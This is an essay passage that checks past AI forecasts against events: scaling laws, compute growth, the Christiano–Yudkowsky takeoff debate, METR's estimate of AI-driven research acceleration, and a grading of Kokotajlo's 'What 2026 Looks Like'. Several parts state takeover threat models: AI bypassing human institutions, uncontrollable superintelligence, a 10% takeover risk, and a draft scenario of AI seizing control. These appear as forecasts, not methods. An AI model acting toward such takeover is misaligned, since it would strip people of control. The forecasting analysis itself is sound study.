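He correctly predicted the direction of all four but expected most of them much too soon. He also expected to solve the problem of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network, by the end of the following month, but nobody has solved it yet. OpenAI chose these emails to show that it had always needed a lot of money, so the selection emphasizes compute. But it left in the failed forecasts, which makes the emails a more believable record.

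For Dario Amodei there is not even an old email to check. He says that in 2017 he wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he has described it in interviews without publishing it. His fullest account is in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026. The memo argued that clever new methods matter little, and listed about seven things that do:

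- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- its quality and breadth
- the length of training
- a goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game
- two technical conditions that keep the calculation numerically stable

By his own account, the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", and text was one approach among several. Its date is also uncertain. He told Patel that he wrote it when GPT-1 had just come out, which was in June 2018, but he may have been thinking of the months when his colleague Alec Radford was still developing GPT-1. The memo came before GPT-2 either way, but if he wrote it after GPT-1 came out, he had already seen the result that he says convinced him about language.

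He described that result in 2023, in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. GPT-1 could predict text, and with a little extra training it could do many other language tasks, so getting the language model right seemed to him "halfway to everywhere". His general belief in scale predated GPT-1. In 2014, new to speech recognition, he joined a group working on it at the Chinese company Baidu. He tried adding layers and data, and the results improved steadily. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until he saw the same pattern in other tasks.

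Evidence from the time supports some of this. Amodei was the first author of a 2015 Baidu paper reporting that each tenfold increase in training data cut the system's errors by about 40%. Gwern's bibliography of scaling research includes another Baidu paper, from December 2017, in which Joel Hestness and colleagues found that error fell predictably with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* also doubts that Amodei is rewriting his past views.

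So by 2017 he probably did expect scale to matter a great deal, but how sure he was is less clear. He told Patel that when he first saw language models scale, in 2019, he gave it "a 50% chance", which he thought was far higher than anyone else would have said. At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event, he dated the recognition of scaling laws to 2019 and 2020, and said that he and his future co-founders were among the first to see it. These accounts are compatible if he had a hunch first and measurements later, but an admirer could still quote the earliest date alongside the strongest version of the claim.

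### GPT-2 and the scaling laws

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version for nine months, saying that people might misuse it. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. The model could answer questions about a passage and translate a little without being trained to do either, but it did both badly. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on BLEU, about a third of the score of the best systems that, like GPT-2, had learned without translated examples.

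Within a week Scott Alexander argued on his blog that these poor results were the interesting part. GPT-2 had learned several skills only because they helped it predict text, and he thought this made it a step toward general intelligence. In January 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2's mistakes showed that predicting words does not lead to understanding, and that the field should try something else. GPT-3 came out four months later, and someone who believed Marcus would have been more surprised by it than someone who believed Alexander.

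Also in January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, published measurements of how language models improve with size. They measured loss, which is the log score from earlier in this account, averaged over every token and calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of *L* means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−*L*). They found that if engineers spend compute efficiently, loss follows a power law:

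*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For that much compute, the formula predicts a loss of (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.05, which is 1.76, and the curve that OpenAI fitted after training GPT-3 gives 1.73. The prediction was good, given that the formula was based on models that had used at most a hundredth as much compute. Researchers at OpenAI published the formula four months before GPT-3 came out, though their own company was about to test it.

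But predicting a model's loss doesn't tell us what the model will be able to do. A loss of 1.73 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 18%, but we can't tell from that whether it can write a program. Amodei compared the problem to weather, where averages are easy to predict and a particular day is hard. Gwern asks whether anyone predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of."

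GPT-3's gain in ability came with an even smaller drop in loss than Gwern's essay suggests. Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure seems to be in bits and the second in natural units. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only a quarter. Anyone who knew the size of this drop beforehand would have had little reason to expect a model that could learn new tasks from a few examples.

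### The argument that compute would run out

In May 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote in OpenAI's blog post "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every three and a half months. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would end in the short term, even though growth this fast seemed to show that scaling would have to stop soon.

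Some readers used the trend to argue for long timelines. GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train in 2020. If spending doubled every 3.4 months, it would double nearly eighteen times in five years and reach about $1 trillion by 2025. They reasoned that nobody would pay that, so the trend had to break, and progress would stall unless AGI came first. In July 2018 Ryan Carey, a safety researcher writing for AI Impacts, did a similar calculation more carefully and concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

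The trend broke even sooner than Carey expected. By Gwern's figures, GPT-3 used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had announced thirty-one months earlier. At the 2018 rate, it would have used about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. AI kept improving anyway, partly because compute grew much more slowly than that, doubling every six to ten months. At these rates, a cost of $5 million would grow to between $320 million and $5 billion by 2025 even if chips never got cheaper, and large companies can afford that.

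A given amount of compute could also improve models more than Kaplan and colleagues had thought. They had recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger networks. In March 2022, DeepMind showed that it was better to increase network size and training text in equal proportion. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but performed better with the same training compute because it was trained on over four times as much text.

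More money was also available than the pessimists assumed. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post written soon after GPT-3, points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. It calls spending $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 "entirely plausible" by comparison. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 used about seventy times as much compute as GPT-3, and Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

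Forum users later discussed how to grade the failed argument. One thought it had been a good point at the time, but that people who had predicted short timelines were right and deserved credit. The person who had brought it up agreed, and saw little sense in crediting people "for being wrong for legible reasons". That is a bit harsh on Carey, whose narrower claim that the trend must end was correct. The error was to infer that progress must end too.

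### After GPT-3

Gwern's essay, the best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis, came out after GPT-3. It defends a strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design they can enlarge almost uniformly, ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks, because such behaviour is the easiest way for a network to do well on all its data.

The essay explains why this might work for text. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare gets it to about 5, and learning which words exist gets it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7. The last small improvements require the most understanding, because what remains to be learned is rare and difficult. A model that guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" needs less than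 0.02 more bits per character than one that always gets it right, and knowing whether someone in a story is still alive saves far less than that.

Gwern, the hypothesis's best-known advocate, never found this argument convincing by itself. He thought a model might need more text than exists, or might go on memorizing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 surprised and persuaded him because its loss was still falling on schedule, when he had expected the improvement to slow down before 100 billion parameters.

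The essay also claims that all this was easy to predict "if you listened to the right people", and names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as the few who would have expected it in 2010. Amodei does not belong on that list. He told Patel that he read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's writing in about 2005 and thought AI was far away, and that AlexNet changed his mind in 2012. The others are easy to pick out now, but in 2010 an outsider would have had to find them among many people who were equally sure of different theories.

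Not everyone who expected more compute to drive progress turned to language models. Legg's company, DeepMind, had more money and staff than OpenAI but did not build GPT-3. Gwern thinks DeepMind held a weaker form of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must still invent a module for each of the brain's abilities, one at a time, and can then scale them up.

Gwern's own forecasts were mostly good. He expected models with 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which companies had built by 2025. He thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach and start an arms race, and this was wrong, though it took until ChatGPT for the race to become obvious. In May 2022 he made a new set of predictions for the following two years, and later added notes on how they had turned out:

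- Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest model of its kind, because the Chinchilla result favoured more text over more parameters. This seems to have held, at least among models whose size is public.
- Video would be the next medium that AI learned to generate. OpenAI showed convincing clips in February 2024.
- Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction".
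- Self-driving cars would make no major progress. He leaves this one ungraded, but by May 2024 Waymo was selling about 50,000 driverless rides a week, so it looks wrong too.

He was better at predicting what the technology would do than what companies would do with it. He defends his mistake about ChatGPT by saying that nobody, even inside OpenAI, foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient website would become.

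GPT-3 also led some people in the safety community to question their own work. One forum commenter wrote in 2020 that much of it would help make "a hypothetical kind of AI safe", not the prosaic kind that companies were building. Christiano had warned of this in 2016. Another commenter replied, fairly, that a safety group that had committed to the AI designs of 2010 might have looked foolish by 2015.

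Yudkowsky most clearly admitted he had been wrong in March 2023, two weeks after the release of GPT-4. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more layers of transformers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Gwern reads the earlier claim narrowly, as doubt that this wave of neural networks would get from successes like AlphaGo to AGI. On that reading the claim could still prove right, since few people call today's models AGI. But Yudkowsky also had a rough idea of where the approach would stop, and GPT-4 went past that point.

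### Forecasters who were also builders

Sutskever, Amodei and Christiano all worked at OpenAI while it was developing the GPT series. According to Filan (2021), Christiano went there after finishing his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. Forecasters deserve little credit for predicting that a system they are helping to build will be built, but if they correctly predict how well it will perform, that shows some understanding of the technology.

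The same distinction applies to AI. The probability that a very large language model succeeds is the probability that somebody builds one multiplied by the probability that it works if built. Builders can raise the first probability as high as they like, but they have much less control over the second.

Suppose an outsider in 2019 thought there was a 10% chance that anyone would build GPT-3 and a 50% chance that it would work if built, or 5% overall. Someone at OpenAI who knew about the plan, and also gave it a 50% chance of working, would say 50%. The likelihood ratio favours the insider by 10 to 1, even though the two agree on how likely the model was to work. A fair comparison uses only the chance each gave the model of working if built. If the outsider had put that chance at 10%, the ratio of 5 to 1 in the insider's favour would reflect real foresight.

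In practice the two are hard to separate, because builders can keep adjusting a project until it succeeds and then describe the result as what they expected. Some kinds of evidence help:

- **A number fixed before the run.** OpenAI could decide to train GPT-3, but it could not decide what the loss would be. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues had published got it nearly right.
- **Results from people with no stake in the forecast.** Hestness and colleagues found similar curves at Baidu before GPT-1 existed, and rival companies' language models later improved in much the same way.
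- **Other things the same people tried to build.** OpenAI wanted robots at least as much as it wanted language models in 2017, and Sutskever expected robotics to be solved first. It closed its robotics team in 2021. Wanting something to work was clearly not enough.

OpenAI's robotics work also weakens the case that the people who built GPT foresaw its success. OpenAI was trying games, robotics and text at the same time, all on the theory that more compute would help, and text is the one people remember. Its leaders foresaw that scale would work somewhere, but they do not seem to have known before GPT-1 that it would work in text.

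Spending money on a prediction is weaker evidence of confidence than it seems. Gwern describes OpenAI's strategy as a startup's bet on a secret that others did not believe. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind by copying its approach, so it had little to lose. Such a bet can make sense even when its chance of success is well below 50%, and Amodei's recollection of 50% odds fits this better than the idea that he always knew it would work.

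How much credit insiders deserve for predicting the dates depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. One forum commenter argued that models were growing anyway, and that other companies would soon have done the same. Gwern's evidence suggests otherwise, at least in the short run. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had announced a comparable model with even a tenth as many parameters, although Google had the money, chips and staff. If OpenAI brought large language models forward by a few years, then GPT-3 arrived in 2020 partly because of OpenAI's decisions, and insiders deserve little credit for getting the timing right.

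Legg's forecast of human-level AI by 2028 needs a similar allowance, since he co-founded DeepMind to build such AI. It needs a smaller allowance than Amodei's or Sutskever's forecasts, because he published the date before DeepMind existed, and a competitor was first to build the models that have done most to make it look plausible.

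## Checking the speed: sudden leap or steady climb?

Early safety researchers also disagreed about how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. People in the field call this transition takeoff and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it lasts and how abruptly it begins. A takeoff lasting years would give people some chance to notice and correct problems, while one lasting days would not.

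### Two forecasts of takeoff

In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued against Hanson that AI would leap ahead in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the AI that made this leap to soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

Christiano published the main rival forecast in "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. He expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. To make this testable, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Doubling in four years requires steady growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1). World output normally grows by 3 or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years, so Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's.

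His main argument is about incentives. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world and make enormous profits. He accepts that big jumps happen, but mostly where few people are working. Individual programmers worked on computer Go, for example, until DeepMind put a large team on it. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could improve itself, leaving few easy gains to find.

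Yudkowsky replied to the essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. They disagreed about whether a slightly worse design has slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our impact. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron produces *k* new ones on average. At *k* = 0.999, one neutron starts a chain of about 1/(1 − *k*) = 1,000 neutrons, which then dies out. At *k* = 1.001, the number doubles about every 700 generations, and nothing in the equation stops it. By this analogy, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it.

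He also doubted that earlier AI would show up in economic statistics. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but getting permission to sell it would still take years. So he expected world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI could bypass human institutions altogether, and he expected everybody to die at that point.

A week later Ajeya Cotra joined them and noticed that they were closer than they sounded. Yudkowsky thought the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anything from two hours to two years, and Christiano expected roughly two years. They found that the real dispute was whether an AI that needed two years would come well before one that needed two hours. Christiano expected that it would, so he ruled out a two-hour step. He guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings,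 and so about thirteen years. The slower AI would need only two of those years, so it would finish about eleven years before the faster one was possible. Yudkowsky doubted that the slower one would have even a two-year head start.

The takeoff Christiano described could still end quickly. He guessed that AI's output would double about once a year while humans did most of the research. After AI took over the research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, they take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total.

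### From a cow to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2015 Scott Alexander illustrated the fast takeoff that worried Bostrom and others. In his example, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1. By February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician guiding it, so we can measure how long it took to reach that point. The starting point is debatable, but GPT-3 is a reasonable choice. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it was neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee, though it beat chimpanzees at many text problems. The proof came six and a half years after GPT-3, or 78 times Alexander's month. In between, people used models that could hold a conversation, then ones that could write useful programs, then ones that could win an Olympiad gold medal.

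Alexander was using a vivid example to explain other people's worry, so it would be unfair to grade him on the exact figure. But Christiano had made a real prediction when he told Yudkowsky that AI would probably move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He also said Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would go quickly from much worse than humans to much better.

Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. He once argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. That argument was about the size of the gap, not how long AI would take to cross it, but he later confirmed in a forum comment that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". A former MIRI employee recalls taking him to mean, at the time, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work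 to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months.

None of this rules out a leap that starts from today's level. Nobody has started building the ring around the sun, and Yudkowsky did not say in his 2008 forecast how capable AI would be when the leap began.

### What they committed to in 2021

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept describing people with Christiano's views as surprised by events, and pressed him to make a prediction. Yudkowsky mostly declined, saying that his confident claims were about AI well beyond human level and that the period before that was turbulent. The table leaves out the Olympiad bet, which Yudkowsky won.

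| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who should be less surprised so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | From about $10 billion a year on research to trillions | "Pretty darn prohibited" | Christiano |
| Revenue from AI | A few hundred billion dollars a year, later probably trillions | Regulation blocks most of it, with possible exceptions | Christiano |
| Ability to write code | Gradual improvement | Some jumps, though stagnation would not be very surprising | Christiano, slightly |
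| Income from writing code | Perhaps under $10 million a year at first, then doubling yearly | A likelier place than most for a sudden jump | Yudkowsky |
| Nvidia, the chip company | Falls behind other companies exposed to AI | No forecast | Neither |
| World output | Very likely to grow 10% in some year before any catastrophe | Stays on trend until the end | Too early to say |

Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in that financial year. In the same month, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion over four years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined revenue rate of $100 billion a year. These sums are still short of trillions, and building data centers is not research in the sense Christiano had in mind. Even so, they would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky than to someone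 who believed Christiano. Yudkowsky could imagine AI earning a trillion dollars from something regulators failed to stop, such as romantic chatbots, though he said this was not his main prediction.

Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was wrong. He thought the company was selling its chips at ten times what they cost and that competitors would soon erode this markup. He proposed testing the forecast by comparing Nvidia's shares with those of TSMC, which manufactures the chips. From September 2021 to the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Christiano admitted at the time that he had already lost money, in relative terms, on a similar bet over the previous year. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own, so he gets no credit for Christiano's mistake.

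The evidence on coding is more mixed. In September 2021, Christiano thought that Codex, OpenAI's first model for writing programs, was not yet useful. It was about a month old, and he expected each version to be somewhat better than the last. METR measures progress by the time horizon, the length of software task (timed by how long a human expert takes) at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly increased the scale of their training.

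A possible jump came soon afterwards, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 two and a half months apart and METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about twelve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) warns against taking the second number literally. METR had few tasks that long, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new model may have been hardly better than the old one, or more than ten times better. The whole record looks like a climb that is getting steeper, which fits Christiano's view a little better than Yudkowsky's. But it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

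Income from coding did jump. If it had started at $10 million a year in 2021 and doubled annually, it would have reached $160 million in 2025. Anthropic said Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. Christiano had offered his figures only as a guess, but he had also said that big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky had said that if he were betting on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like Codex. He deserves some credit, though he added that he was reluctant to make the bet.

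In September 2025, a forum commenter who had reread part of the exchange reached a similar verdict. The commenter thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because he had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother improvement in coding, but found it hard to be sure because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

### Has takeoff begun?

Others think it is too early to judge either man's predictions. In another forum discussion, one user pointed out that world output has not doubled in four years and AI has had no discernible effect on it. By Christiano's definition, then, takeoff has not started, and we have hardly any evidence about how fast it will be. Another user answered that takeoff has begun in a form nobody modelled, with AI that is not AGI but already makes programmers and mathematicians more productive.

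A further reply noted that this answer fits poorly with Christiano's expectation that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. If takeoff is under way now, while the economy still looks normal, it is closer to what he would call fast.

The start of self-improvement may also be hard to recognize. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that it has no single starting moment, though he still finds it useful to talk about the point when humans are less and less involved and progress keeps accelerating.

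In 2021 Christiano said that at some point AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research, and that the next doubling might take only another six months. He suggested this as something to look for, but Yudkowsky asked how anyone could measure it: "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

METR has since tried to measure it at one company. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers:

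- Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
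- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this guess substantially uncertain.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

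The range from 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that Yudkowsky had a point about the Y-axis. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

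If METR is roughly right, its result still resembles what Christiano described, with people and AI together gradually speeding up research. But it falls short of his sign because it concerns one company and AI accounts for only part of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, which fits METR's guess (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Lifland and Halstead work with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

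### What Christiano expects now

Christiano now gives shorter dates than most people would associate with a slow takeoff. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on November 16, he said there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wanted AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could keep their models and methods secure. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

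Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes Christiano saying that there is "very little chance" of making the transition in a way that "looks smooth". In context, he seems to mean that the transition would be chaotic and hard to manage, not that he has adopted Yudkowsky's view. Progress can be free of sudden jumps and still be too fast for governments to respond. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

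The timing also fits his 2021 schedule. If AI research reached double speed around November 2026, the next doubling took six months, and each one after that took half as long as the last, the doublings would finish around November 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

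It fits much less well with his 2018 test. For world output to double over four years before it doubles in one, growth would have to speed up very soon. If output grows by 3% a year for two more years, it would then have to grow by about 37% a year for the following two to complete the doubling. This is possible even if superintelligence arrives in 2027, because factories and power plants take time to build. But by giving superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, Christiano also implies a substantial chance that his economic forecast will fail.

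Several people think forecasts like these go well beyond METR's evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether that automation leads to superintelligence. Progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't collect quickly. He also suspects that much of the speed-up came from extra computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final models. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

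### What would favor each view from here

The clearest sign for Christiano's view would be AI making the world economy grow 10% in a year. When he and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, as long as it was not just a rebound from a recession. Christiano also expected the companies that make AI and its hardware to account for 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI takes over its own improvement. It would help his case if several companies stayed close together, and if each new ability first appeared in a weaker, less useful form. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. A long slowdown would count against the idea that large revenues come well before superintelligence.

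Yudkowsky's view would be more plausible if today's kind of language model stalled and a single new design then moved far ahead. He said the decisive system might be a "weird prototype off to one side" of the main investment, as the Wright brothers' airplane was when most money went to other ways to travel. A modest project that overtook companies spending a hundred times as much would be strong evidence for him. An AI that went from needing human researchers to surpassing them within weeks would also be strong evidence, especially if economic growth was still about 3%.

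Much of Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to confirm in time. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not win a bet about world growth "until doom", and Yudkowsky answered that there might be "some tiny utility" in having people declare him right six months beforehand. This is a disadvantage for a forecast, because an observer who sees ordinary growth in 2027 can't tell whether AI is about to leap or will take another twenty years.

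Lifland and colleagues consider it likely that AI will speed up AI research over a year or so, with each stage building on the one before, while the rest of the economy hardly changes. In 2021 Christiano called something like this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible, and thought it unlikely. If it happens, he will have been right about how AI research accelerates, and Yudkowsky will have been right that there would be little warning in world output. If companies or governments slow development instead, neither forecast will get a clean test, because both described what happens when nobody stops it.

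## Grading a written scenario: Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

Yudkowsky and Christiano made few firm predictions about the years before AGI. A month before their 2021 debate, Daniel Kokotajlo had published a detailed story about those years. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, and wrote it for a workshop on imagining how AI might develop. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) came out on August 6, 2021, nearly sixteen months before ChatGPT, and covers each year from 2022 to 2026.

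Kokotajlo wrote the chapter for 2022 first, then wrote each later year as if everything in the earlier chapters had happened. He did this to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do. To get enough detail he had to make things up, and he sometimes kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold this against him should first show a more accurate and equally detailed story that they had written in 2021.

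A story like this is almost certain to get something wrong. If it contains 35 statements, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them come true is 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. It makes more sense to grade the statements one at a time, remembering that those about 2024 assume 2022 and 2023 went as written.

Kokotajlo never published the rest of the story. In a comment soon after ChatGPT came out, he said that his median date for AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that in his unfinished draft of 2027 AI takes over from humans. He wanted this on record because he suspected that many readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. Grading the published years can't show whether this much bolder prediction was right.

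### The 2025 grading

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum user graded every statement in the first three chapters that seemed to be a meaningful prediction, including vague ones such as "The hype is building".

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sum of the three years | Total as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
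| Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| All statements | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

The yearly figures add up to 9 "partly correct" and 7 "incorrect" predictions, which doesn't match the published totals for those grades. The overall total of 35 is right, though a commenter who noticed the mismatch wrongly said it should be 37. The published totals for the three grades add up to 33, the number of predictions the grader reports finding by hand. A language model then found two more, which the grader may have added to the yearly figures but forgotten to add to the grade totals.

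On this count, 54% of the statements were fully correct, with the share falling from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader gave each statement 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant everyone already knew it and 5 meant there was no trend behind it. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score of up to 10. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness (the table implies 1.34) and 3.37 for smartness. Arb, a research group, had used the same scales on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 and 2.50. The comparison means little, as the grader acknowledges, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most a little over three.

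The grader spent about an hour on the task, less than two minutes per statement, and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. The grader changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, who by then worked with Kokotajlo and had not checked every statement. The difficulty scores are especially doubtful because they depend on remembering in 2025 what experts had expected in 2021. The grader also initially supported Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run of 2024 by citing a DeepSeek model that had used about a fourteenth as much compute. After a commenter suggested xAI's Grok-2, which was much closer, the grader cited that instead.

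The grader also tried to automate the work with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. A program cut the essay into pieces of up to 1,000 tokens and ran the model over them twice, once to list the predictions and once to look for any it had missed. The model listed 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23 of them. The model sometimes merged several predictions into one or attached the wrong year, and it graded a prediction for 2030, which was still in the future.

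The model graded only the 19 statements about 2022 and 2023, because its training data ended in October 2023, and it graded them poorly. Its correctness marks differed from the human grader's by 0.75 on average, on a scale spanning two points. By the table, giving every statement a 2 would have matched the human marks better, with an average difference of 0.47, and giving every statement a 1 would have done about as well as the model, at 0.74. The model had no web access, and far stronger models exist now, so this trial is weak evidence of what automatic grading could achieve today.

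### What he got right

In the story, companies train their models in 2022 to hold engaging conversations. People pay for these chatbots because they are fun, while intellectuals consider them shallow, and by 2023 "the hype is insane". Kokotajlo was starting to feel that he had overemphasized chatbots when ChatGPT came out. He admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. But he underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September.

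He was also close on costs and revenue. For 2023 he predicted that the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would earn that back in revenue within about a year. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Collier points out that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023, though the company still lost money overall. For 2024 he predicted that models would not get substantially bigger and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Companies trained some bigger models that year, but his compute estimate was good. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest models with a published figure, used 3.8 × 10²⁵.

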